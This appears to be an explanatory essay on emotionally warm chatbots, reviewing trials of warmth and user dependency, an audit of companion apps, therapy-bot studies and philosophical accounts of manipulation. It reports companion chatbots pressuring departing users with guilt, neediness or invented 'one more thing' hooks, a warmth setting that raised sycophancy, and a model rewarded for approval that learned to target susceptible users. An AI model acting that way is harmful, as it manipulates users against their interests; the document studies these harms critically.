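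A written instruction would have been simpler, but users can override it by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. In simulated tests, such requests shifted the instructed models by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than 0.25 points.

As a side effect, the vector raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy from 37% to 89% over a somewhat wider range of doses than the trials used. The friendlier chatbots were therefore probably more flattering too, so the trials can't fully separate the effects of friendliness and flattery.

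### Four weeks of liking and wanting

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses, from −1 to +1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

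Because the researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, topic and memory setting, differences between those groups are good evidence of cause and effect. They did not randomise people between the month-long trial and the single session, so differences between the two trials could partly reflect who signed up for each. Most of the main results compare the two warm doses with the two cold ones, which measures the effect of a warm chatbot relative to a cold one rather than the effect of having a chatbot at all.

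People found the warm versions more engaging and likeable but no more helpful. They rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 higher for engagement in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth, because they were tiring of the warm versions and coming to enjoy the cold ones more. The warm versions also improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones, and this benefit faded as well.

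Engagement and attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because a chatbot puts people off when it claims a life story or shows too much emotion. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models and found that the typical 2025 release behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.28. Scores had been rising by almost a point a year on a 10-point scale, so ordinary assistants were moving towards the setting with the strongest effects.

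While the appeal of the warm versions faded, separation distress grew. Each Friday, the researchers asked how much people agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This sadness was higher overall with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Some of the sadness may have been about the end of a paid routine, since 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study.

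The researchers therefore added a test of behaviour at the end, when they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra money, yet 44% accepted. People in the month-long trial were about twice as likely to accept as people who had had a single session, although that comparison wasn't randomised. In the randomised comparison of warmer and colder chatbots, the goodbye rate was highest for a moderately warm one but also fairly high for the coldest, and the warm and cold versions didn't differ reliably overall.

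The researchers detected no lasting benefit from warmth. Emotional health, measured with questionnaires about depression, anxiety and wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of the warm and cold versions (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social contact, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a very small average effect over four weeks.

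People who talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers suspect that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, because the political group had improved compared with the single-session group while the personal group had stayed level. But that explanation relies on the comparison with the single-session group, which wasn't randomised, and all these effects are tiny.

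### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide people who react badly, so the researchers also looked at individual trends. They counted participants as showing signs of dependency if their separation distress rose during the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants, while distress and liking both rose in another 45%.

The profile was more common with warm versions than with cold ones. The researchers expressed the difference as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology:

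number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm versions − risk with cold versions) = 23

For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more fitted the dependency profile. That is roughly 25% compared with 21%, calculated from the odds ratio of 1.28. The number fell from 23 to 11 when the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and people who discussed politics with a cold one. Companion apps combine warmth with personal conversation, so 11 may be the more relevant figure for them.

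"Dependency" is a strong word for what the researchers measured. They classified people only by the direction of two trends, so someone who liked the chatbot slightly less and missed it slightly more would count. They didn't diagnose addiction or check whether people were neglecting their work or friends. They also used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase in risk, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The result is a reasonable warning, but the true number could be far from 23.

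Over the month, people with warm versions became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. They also rated AI systems about 5 points more likely to be conscious. Neither effect appeared a month after a single session, so an experiment with one conversation per person would probably have missed both.

### When a user says goodbye

The Oxford researchers built a friendly chatbot to test its effects on people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) instead examined how companion apps already on sale respond when someone tries to leave.

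Researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, say goodbye after four exchanges, and record the app's reply. Two of them then judged 200 replies from each app. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5%, Replika at 31% and Talkie at 57%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding them back.

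The audit doesn't show that the companies planned any of this, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters. Some of the clinginess may come from those characters' descriptions. A model could also learn it in training if longer conversations earned higher rewards.

The tactic also affects only people who say goodbye. Users did so in 11.5% of recorded conversations with Flourish and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If the five audited apps had similar rates, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would include one of these replies. The people who see them are probably the more engaged users, because goodbyes were more common in longer conversations.

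In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then chose one of three goodbye messages and received one of six replies at random. After the reply, they could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

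| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
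| Exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

All five pressuring replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Promising one more thing worked best, and De Freitas and colleagues report that messages increased by up to 14 times. That figure is accurate but makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no further messages. The best tactic kept people about 82 seconds longer. Part of the gain also comes from the wording of the reply, since someone who wants to hear the one more thing has to write back.

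### Curiosity and anger, but not guilt

Several of the replies seem meant to make the user feel guilty. To find out which emotions kept people talking, the researchers asked participants how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt just after the reply. Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Anger was linked to more messages and more words after every pressuring reply, but not to more time, which suggests that people stayed just long enough to tell the chatbot off. Feeling guilty or entertained didn't explain any of the effects.

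So the replies could work without producing the emotion they seemed designed to evoke. When Jessie claimed to exist only for the user, one person answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Users may need a longer relationship than a 15-minute chat with a stranger to feel guilty, so this result may not apply to someone who has used the same companion for a year.

Many participants who kept writing after a pressuring reply were being polite. The researchers read 250 such conversations. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were courteous about it. A company that counted those messages as engagement would be counting messages from people who were trying to leave.

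The evidence about emotions is weaker than the evidence about behaviour. The researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, which participants rated only after they had finished. Someone who stayed for several minutes might conclude from this that they had been curious. But a second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the role of curiosity. The promise of one more thing raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. The tactic worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

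People who read the needy reply or the one about grabbing an arm were much more likely to say that they would leave the app and criticise it, and that the company deserved to be sued. The reply that promised one more thing did not measurably increase any of these responses. A company that cared only about its own interests would therefore have good reason to drop the first two replies and keep the third.

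This comparison may understate the downsides of teasing. The experiment that measured them used a rather curt neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", and a warmer goodbye might have made the teasing line look worse. All these ratings are also of what people say they would do with an app that doesn't exist. Real users might put up with more than they say they would, or they might tire of hearing about one more thing every night. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary of the research, adds that people who sense an intention to manipulate them become less responsive to curiosity. Whether the teasing line is manipulation depends on how one defines the term.

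### Systems built to relieve distress

Claims of benefit need the same scrutiny as claims of harm. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot trained on therapy dialogues selected by experts. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues describe it in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025). Through adverts on Meta's platforms, they recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to Therabot or a waiting list and measured symptoms after four and eight weeks.

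Therabot's users improved significantly, with depressive symptoms falling by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Because these are changes in recognised symptoms over several weeks, they are better evidence of benefit than a good mood at the end of a chat.

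The percentages describe how much Therabot's users improved, not how much more they improved than people on the waiting list. Some people with depression get better without treatment, and people often volunteer for a trial when they feel at their worst. The improvement due to Therabot is the difference between the groups, which will be smaller than 51% if the waiting group improved at all. People on a waiting list also know they aren't getting the treatment, which may affect how they rate themselves.

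Staff in the trial also read every message after Therabot had sent it and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. An app with millions of users would struggle to do the same. The Dartmouth researchers warn that without oversight by clinicians, such systems can be dangerous for someone in a crisis.

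The case for continuing this work is also strong. Nicholas Jacobson, who led it, points out in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Without a chatbot, many of them would realistically get no treatment, so for them it is fair to compare the chatbot with a waiting list.

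In a newer trial, reported in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel and Schimpf (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either a survey alone or a survey followed by one session with overit, a chatbot that helped them reinterpret what had happened. A week later, distress on a standard scale had fallen by 5.4 points more in the chatbot group, an effect of 0.70 standard deviations among people who completed the trial. A smaller advantage remained after a month, although the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

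This is a large effect for one conversation. But the control group had no conversation, so the trial can't show whether the reinterpretation helped or whether having something patient to talk to was enough.

Reviews that combine several trials suggest that the measured benefit of a chatbot depends heavily on what it is compared with. In a 2026 review of studies with university students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by about 0.41 standard deviations compared with little or no help. Two comparisons with another conversational program showed no reliable extra benefit, but the estimate was so imprecise that a large effect in either direction remains possible. For anxiety, the student review found a benefit of 0.44 standard deviations, while another 2026 review of eight studies, *The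 effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found almost none. The second review's estimate for depression, 0.40, was close to the student review's.

A chatbot designed to provide relief can probably reduce depression in the short term, at least compared with nothing. This is consistent with the British trials, in which a month of talking to a warm model made no difference to emotional health. Therabot's users had serious symptoms and received techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, while the British participants were members of the public talking to a general-purpose model. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports an intermediate case, in which a system designed around research on wellbeing improved wellbeing in people without a clinical condition but had no effect on their depression, anxiety or stress.

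None of these results shows whether warmth itself helps people recover. Researchers could test this by giving half of Therabot's users the same exercises in a businesslike style. If those users recovered just as well, developers could provide the treatment with less risk of attachment, but if they gave up after a few days, warmth would be worth some of that risk.

### What a month can't show

The conversations with the robot lasted five minutes and Jessie's lasted fifteen. The main British trial ran for four weeks, and Therabot's researchers followed people for eight. People can use a companion app for years, and the effects over that time could be better or worse than any of these experiments suggest. The British researchers measured how sad people were on the last day but not how they felt a week later. The sadness may have passed within days, or people may have downloaded a companion app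 to replace what they had lost.

Paid participants also talk for as long as the researchers ask them to. Five to ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends and sleep, so the trial could hardly detect whether a chatbot takes time away from them. A person who chooses to talk for four hours every night is in a different situation, and may be a different kind of person. Surveys of heavy users can describe that situation, but researchers can't easily tell from a survey whether the chatbot made people lonely or they were lonely before they started using it.

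Even large trials can miss rare harms. Participants in the British trials could press a button to report harm, but they used it only for technical problems. When none of n people reports a harm, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible risk of such a report at about 3/n. For the 1,996 people who talked to the chatbot in the month-long trial, that is 0.15%, which would be 150,000 people among 100 million users. The trial also excluded anyone under 18, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that adolescents make up a large share of companion users and may be easier to influence.

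The models will have changed by the time any long study ends. Llama-3.1-70B was already well behind the best systems when the British trials began in 2025, and newer models may be more persuasive or better at detecting distress.

Companies could answer some of these questions with less risk to users than a new experiment on attachment. A company whose app already sends replies that pressure people to stay could turn those replies off for a random half of its adult users for a year, then compare the two groups' sleep, friendships and loneliness as well as their time on the app. No user would face more pressure than they do now.

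## When producing a feeling counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between persuading people with reasons and forcing them to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics commonly called manipulation, most of which work at least partly through a feeling, including guilt trips, charm, sulking, and stoking someone's fear until they change their mind. But a doctor who lets a heavy drinker see how alarming their scan looks is not manipulating them, so using a feeling to influence someone is not enough to make it manipulation.

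Philosophers disagree about what else is needed for producing a feeling to count as manipulation. Their answers matter for judging whether a companion chatbot that begs its user to stay wrongs the user or is only irritating.

### Getting round a person's reasoning

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is a hypothetical subliminal message, "Drink Coke", that sends people to the fridge without their noticing or thinking about it. The account explains why manipulation seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion, which works only if the other person thinks.

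Hardly any real manipulation works like this. Someone being guilt-tripped, for example, may think hard about whether to give in. A looser definition counts any influence that works by something other than reasons, but this is far too broad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples show, it would include graphic warnings about smoking, asking someone to imagine being treated as they treat others, and dressing up for a date, which few people would call manipulation.

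The looser version also treats every appeal to emotion as suspect, as if a person reasoned best when they felt nothing.

### Feelings that fit the facts

Someone who smells gas and feels afraid is responding to a good reason to leave the house. If they felt no fear, they would be reasoning worse. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when the situation is as the emotion presents it, so fear fits danger and grief fits loss.

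Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, distinguish whether a feeling is fitting from whether it is reasonable, prudent or moral. Fear of tsunamis is fitting because they are dangerous, but it is unreasonable in someone who fears them because they think tsunamis cause genetic mutations. Anger at a gunman may be fitting and reasonable but imprudent, because showing it could get you killed. Pleasure at someone else's pain may be morally objectionable because it treats the pain as funny. Pleasant feelings can fail these tests as easily as unpleasant ones. For example, pride in a nephew's maths result isn't fitting if he cheated.

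Emotions also direct attention, so a feeling that fits one situation can distort a decision about another. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes a couple, Jack and Jill, deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and Jack reminds her of this so that she will be too anxious to argue. Her worry fits her situation at work, but it has no bearing on which family to visit.

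Guilt is fitting when you have wronged someone, as you may have if you walked out on a sobbing friend. A user who closes a companion app has probably not wronged it, because there is no good evidence that today's companion programs suffer when a user leaves. If an AI system could be hurt, some guilt towards it might be fitting. For now, guilt towards a chatbot seems closer to the guilt people can feel about throwing out an old teddy bear, even when they know it has no feelings.

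### Leading someone astray

Noggle defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and emotions should be appropriate and draw attention to what matters. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it.

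Under this definition, the same technique can be innocent or manipulative, depending on whether the person using it is trying to lead someone astray. Vividly describing starving children can be a fair way to get a listener to give the children's suffering the weight it deserves. A therapist may innocently use conditioning to help a patient want what the patient already thinks is best.

People often disagree about which feeling is appropriate, so the definition must specify whose view counts. Noggle uses the influencer's view, by analogy with lying. Someone who says something false but believes it hasn't lied, and likewise an advertiser who believes that a car will make its owner youthful and attractive doesn't manipulate anyone by suggesting it. Noggle accepts this result and adds that sincere influence can be wrong for other reasons, as when a racist stirs up fears that he shares.

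This view is hard to accept for AI products. It implies that if the head of an AI companion company believed users ought to feel guilty about neglecting their companions, the company could make millions of people feel guilty without manipulating any of them.

Nagging can work without causing any false belief or unfitting emotion. A parent whose teenager asks for a new phone forty times may give in simply to get some peace. Many philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as another form of manipulation, alongside trickery. In a later book, *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle tries to unite the two forms by saying that both work by causing mistakes. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. That seems right for some pressure, but the parent may have judged correctly that buying the phone was worth it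 for some peace.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation is essentially hidden influence. Manipulators deliberately steer someone's decision without the person's awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness. The more closely they tailor the influence to one person's weaknesses, the more worrying it is. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same authors, argues that online manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy, their ability to make decisions that they recognise as their own.

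They argue for this with two stories about martinis. In one, your friends parade martinis in front of you although you shouldn't drink. You know what they are doing, so if you give in, the choice is still yours. In the other, your friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking and that you worry about your weight. They quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Here your friends have manipulated you, even though you would agree that the decision was good. This directly challenges Noggle, because your friends moved you towards the ideal.

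One real example comes from a leaked Facebook document from 2017. According to press reports, it described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook denied offering such targeting. The advert itself might be ordinary, but a teenager would not know why it had appeared just then.

An open guilt trip is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021) borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in *(Online) manipulation*. Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that "your mother and I will be sick with fear". She feels terrible and cancels. Her father has hidden nothing, but most people would say he manipulated her.

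Susser and colleagues reply that such an appeal is coercion if the person can't resist it, and that otherwise the person has merely acted on a bad reason. This keeps the definition simple but misses what seems distinctive about the father's behaviour, since he is neither threatening Janice nor just giving her a poor argument about crime in New York.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. This definition puts some of the responsibility on the victim and may encourage governments to educate the public when they should be restraining companies. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also criticising "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. A company could be guilty of such a practice even if many of its users saw through it.

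### Careless influence

By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator chooses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether it will show the person any reasons they may have for responding that way.

Suppose a car salesman tells a customer to imagine what their colleagues will think when they see the car. Even if he sincerely believes it is the right car for the customer, he is a manipulator because he would have used the line whether or not it helped the customer see why the car was a good choice. This explanation also applies to Janice's father, if he was looking for whatever would keep her at home, and to hidden influence.

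The definition also covers a parent singing a lullaby, who wants the baby to feel calm and doesn't care whether the song reveals a reason for calm. Klenk accepts that parents can count as manipulating young children and suspects that they are often right to do so, because the definition isn't meant to imply that manipulation is wrong. To decide which products to object to, we therefore need a separate account of when carelessness about someone's reasons is wrong.

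### Five products

These philosophers weren't writing about the five products below, so the verdicts are inferences from their definitions. The horror game frightens a player who bought it for that purpose. A worried person chooses to open the calming app, which leads them through slow breathing. The support bot steers a man whose wife has died towards cheerful subjects until his messages sound happier. When a user says goodbye, the companion says it will be lonely and asks them to stay. The fundraising bot makes people feel pity by accurately describing a seal caught in a net.

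| | Bypassing reason | Noggle | Susser and colleagues | Klenk | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror game | Partly | No | No | Yes, but probably harmless | No |
| Calming app | Partly | No, if the designer thinks calm is appropriate | No | Yes, unless it tries to show why calm makes sense | No |
| Support bot | No | Yes, if the designer thinks his grief is appropriate | Yes, if he doesn't know he is being steered | Yes, if only his mood matters | No |
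| Pleading companion | No | Yes, if the designer thinks guilt is inappropriate | No, unless something else is hidden | Yes | Yes |
| Fundraising bot | No | No, if the pity is in proportion | No, if its purpose is clear | Only if the facts don't matter to it | Only if it won't take no for an answer |

The horror game comes closest to literally bypassing reason, because a sudden noise makes people jump before they can think. It doesn't fail Noggle's test, even though the player is in no danger, because the designer isn't trying to mislead the player about that. Within the story the monster is dangerous, and the player has paid to take the story seriously for a few hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats playing on emotions in drama as a case where the usual presumption against manipulation doesn't apply.

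Even in entertainment, hiding an influence could make it manipulative. Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* mentions *Before We Disappear*, a 2024 film that uses computer vision to interpret viewers' emotions and choose one of three endings. The camera is part of the entertainment if viewers know about it. But Susser and colleagues would have grounds to object to any resulting influence on viewers if a cinema installed the same system secretly, even though the film would be no more frightening.

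The calming app shows a weakness in judging influence only by whether the emotion fits the situation. Suppose its user has found a lump and is waiting to see a doctor. Her fear is fitting, but lying awake with it does her no good, and an app that helps her sleep is surely not leading her astray. The judgment therefore also has to consider prudence, or whether the feeling is good for her. An app that relaxed her so much that she cancelled the appointment would be leading her astray.

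Similarly, the widower's grief is fitting, but he may still want a cheerful evening. If he asks for distraction, the bot is doing what he wants. If he wants to talk about his wife and the bot keeps changing the subject because doing so raises his mood score, it is overriding a feeling he has good reason to have and may not want to lose. A separate objection, based on the hidden influence account, is that he thinks he is simply having a conversation.

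The accounts disagree most about the pleading companion. Susser and colleagues considered a very similar case, Uber's messages to drivers who were trying to log off, such as "Make more money, don't stop now!" They decided these weren't manipulative, because drivers could see what Uber was doing. They would be more worried if Uber secretly timed the messages to drivers' unpaid bills. By the same reasoning, an open plea from a companion isn't manipulative, but it could be if the app pleaded only on nights when the user's messages suggested loneliness.

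On the hidden influence account, promising "one more thing" may be worse than sending a needy reply, even though people minded the promise least in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. With a needy reply, users can at least see that the aim is to make them stay. If a company invents the "one more thing" purely to delay people, it gives them a false belief and hides the reason for the message. On Noggle's account, both tactics can be manipulative, because the needy reply can produce unfitting guilt and the promise can produce curiosity about something that doesn't exist.

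It seems wrong to excuse the plea just because it is obvious. Janice's father was obvious too, and people can feel pressured by an appeal they fully understand. But pressure isn't always wrong on balance. If a user says goodbye because they intend to kill themselves that night, a plea to stay until help arrives is easy to justify. The pressure would still be a reason to prefer a gentler approach if one would work as well.

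The fundraising bot resembles Noggle's example of the starving children, and true facts about a suffering animal are a good reason for pity. The appeal may still make one photogenic seal seem more important than less appealing animals in greater danger, but many charity leaflets do the same.

Klenk's account adds a stricter test, which depends on why the bot uses true facts. If its training rewarded only donations and the facts just happened to be in its instructions, the bot would be manipulative, even though a bot whose developers cared about informing donors could send exactly the same message without being so. Engineers could look for the difference by telling the bot that the seals are recovering well. If it still tries to evoke pity, the facts weren't guiding its appeal.

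### Manipulation without a manipulator

Noggle and Susser et al. both hold that manipulation requires intention, but software can produce the same effects without anyone planning them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whichever ones increase a particular behaviour. Such an algorithm could end up using a guilt trip that nobody wrote or wanted.

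Dropping the requirement of intention altogether goes too far, because sunny weather that put shoppers in a mood to spend would then count as manipulating them. But requiring intention means that a company that wrote a guilt trip could avoid the charge of manipulation by letting an algorithm discover the same one. Some philosophers compromise by saying that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like", which may be accurate but doesn't help a user decide whether to complain.

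Current training methods involve different degrees of human intention. A developer who names a target emotion in the instructions, or rewards one in training, plainly intends the feeling. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, the model was rewarded only for approval and learned on its own to target susceptible users. The influence on the user can be just as strong when the developer's intention is less specific.

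The philosopher Marcia Baron offers a more useful standard. On her view, a person can manipulate someone by aiming to get them to act a certain way while being reckless about the means, even without being aware of that aim. This is a fairly good description of a company that rewards a model for long conversations and never checks how the model prolongs them.

It also fits Noggle's reason for requiring an intention, which is that it makes little sense to forbid people to act manipulatively if they can't tell when they are doing it. A company usually can tell, because it can read a sample of the replies. Susser and colleagues argue that accidental influences don't threaten our sense of being in charge of our lives, since everyone expects some. But a plea that survives training because it keeps people online isn't purely a matter of chance.

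It is harder to say whether the program itself manipulates. Klenk's definition requires something that has an aim and disregards a person's reasons. Rewarding a model for producing an emotion gives it something like an aim, and the model may disregard reasons because nothing in its training made it take them into account. One can test for that by changing the facts the model is given and seeing whether its replies change, without deciding whether it has a mind. It makes more sense to blame the people who built the model, because they can answer for what they did.

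### Sympathy that the user knows is simulated

Deceiving someone normally means causing them to believe something false. In this narrow sense, simulated empathy doesn't deceive a user who really understands that the program feels nothing. When the program says it is sorry to hear their news, they don't believe it feels sorrow, just as a theatre audience doesn't believe that the actor playing Hamlet has lost his father.

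People's understanding is often partial, though. A user may know that a companion is software and still believe its claim to have been thinking about them all afternoon. Someone may also know that the sympathy is simulated without knowing that its purpose is to sell them a subscription. Understanding can also weaken over time. In the four-week British trial, people who talked to warm chatbots became somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious.

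Even fully understanding an attempt at influence may not protect someone much from it. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who doesn't plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why, tries to ignore them, and starts to doubt her decision anyway.

Only some feelings are a fitting response to simulated sympathy. Relief at having put a problem into words is fitting because it doesn't depend on anyone else's feelings. Feeling understood may be partly fitting if the reply describes the problem accurately. Feeling loved is not fitting if the program doesn't love the user. Designers can therefore use lines like "That sounds exhausting" fairly freely, but should be much more careful with "I've been worried about you all day". The second line makes a false claim about the program, and if a user half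 believes it, their comfort depends on that claim.

Curry and Cercas Curry argue that performed empathy gives a "false sense of validity or importance", a problem that affects even well-informed users. When a friend sympathises with your anger at your sister, that is some evidence that you have a point, because friends sometimes tell you to calm down. Sympathy from a program that supports everybody is not evidence that your anger is justified.

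### The case against empathetic machines

Curry and Cercas Curry go further and argue that conversational AI shouldn't try to regulate people's emotions at all, because emotions serve a purpose. Grief shows the grieving person and those around them how much they valued what they lost. Anger at a boss who passes over the best candidate because of her gender can lead an employee to write a complaint. A chatbot that soothed that anger might make the employee feel better but leave the injustice in place. Curry and Cercas Curry argue that people should be free of unpleasant feelings because there is nothing to be upset about, not because somebody has invented "an emotional pacifier".

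Someone has to judge which feelings to soothe and which to encourage. A good friend does this partly from knowledge of your character. The friend may encourage your anger if you rarely stand up for yourself, but play down your pride if you tend to be arrogant, even when the pride is earned. A chatbot would need to know you equally well and have a defensible idea of good character. The authors think it can do neither, because it doesn't understand the emotion, and that it can't take responsibility for a bad judgement.

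They also doubt that empathy deserves its good reputation. They cite other scholars who argue that people feel more empathy for members of their own race, that empathy is easy to exploit, and that extreme cruelty often depends on knowing what will hurt. A machine that imitated human empathy too faithfully might copy its favouritism.

The errors that Ibrahim and colleagues later found in models trained to sound warm support the warning about indiscriminate soothing, but that warning doesn't justify a ban on regulating emotions. A model can ask what happened before it offers comfort, and it can tell someone that their anger seems justified. Human friends also misjudge how to respond to emotions, and we ask them to keep trying and use better judgment.

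A chatbot can't avoid affecting feelings. If someone writes that their mother died this morning, a neutral summary of how to register a death will still affect them emotionally, probably for the worse. Curry and Cercas Curry allow that validating feelings may help in psychotherapy and education. This exception could be large, since people often bring the same troubles to a general assistant.

### Reading emotions and steering them

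Farina's objection concerns systems that recognise what people feel. On this view, acting autonomously involves reflecting on whether your motives match your own beliefs and desires. Emotions contribute to that reflection by making your values vivid or, on a stronger theory, by settling your moral judgements before you start looking for reasons. Either way, someone who controls your emotions can influence what you decide while you believe you thought it through.

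Farina illustrates this with a hypothetical recommendation system. It learns from a user's writing, clicks and scrolling speed that articles on a certain issue make her angry. The last time she was angry, she posted a comment, got many replies and stayed online. The system's task is to increase her time on the platform, so it shows her another such article. She might also sign a petition or join a group out of anger that someone else selected for her.

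Inaccurate emotion recognition offers users some protection from manipulation for now. Farina calls this inaccuracy the problem of "knowing too little", and solving it would create the problem of "knowing too much". The face-reading program in the robot study was far too inaccurate to create the second problem, but systems may become much more accurate by learning how a particular person shows emotion.

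The argument is convincing about the invented system but less so about recognition itself. A nurse who notices that a patient is frightened uses the same kind of information to explain the procedure again. Farina accepts that a system could also help people, for instance by warning someone whose emotions tend to lead them into dangerous behaviour. The problem comes from combining recognition with a goal that the user doesn't share or know about. Banning recognition wouldn't solve it, because a system could learn that certain articles keep the user online without classifying her as angry.

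The philosopher Sarah Buss questions whether manipulation undermines autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person might not object to every kind of manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. She is right that the angry user still decides what to post, but that decision can serve the user badly if somebody has arranged for them to make it while furious about something that hardly matters to them.

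### Carers, artists and the cost of coldness

Defenders of emotional AI can point out that people routinely shape one another's feelings. Carers speak softly to frightened patients, and composers write music to make strangers cry. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't inherently bad and acts as a "lubricant" in social life. He defines it broadly enough to include quietly putting an insecure guest at ease by means other than giving reasons. It would be odd to condemn a chatbot for doing what we admire in a host simply because the chatbot is a machine.

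The comparison supports some products much better than others. The horror game is close to a horror film, and the calming app is close to a relaxation tape. The pleading companion has fewer respectable human equivalents. A care worker would probably lose her job if she told lonely clients that ending the visit would make her miserable, so that her agency could bill for more minutes. Carers also get tired, have other clients and go home, which limits how much of anyone's life they can fill. A companion app has none of these limits unless its developer adds them.

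Artists usually have less control over an individual than a chatbot does. A novelist can make millions of readers cry, but can't see that one of them cries more easily on Sundays and rewrite the chapter for that reader. Personal tailoring isn't necessarily wrong, since good carers do it constantly. But a chatbot can combine an artist's reach with a carer's knowledge of the person. Artists' emotional influence is usually defended partly on the grounds that they can't tailor it to each person, and carers' tailoring partly on the grounds that they reach few people.

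Refusing to build warm systems would also do some harm. The harm may be small for most people, since warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health in the British trial. It could be much greater for someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis, has nobody to call at that hour, and stops reading because the reply is impersonal. That person may need accurate information more than sympathy, but a little sympathy could keep them reading long enough to get it.

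## What a user's consent would require

Someone who buys a horror game has agreed to feel afraid, which is the main reason nobody accuses the designer of cruelty. Whether the makers of a calming app or a companion chatbot can use the same defence depends on the quality of their users' consent. Like performers, users need to know what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, agree only within set limits, and be able to withdraw. They must also understand what they are told and have the mental capacity to decide.

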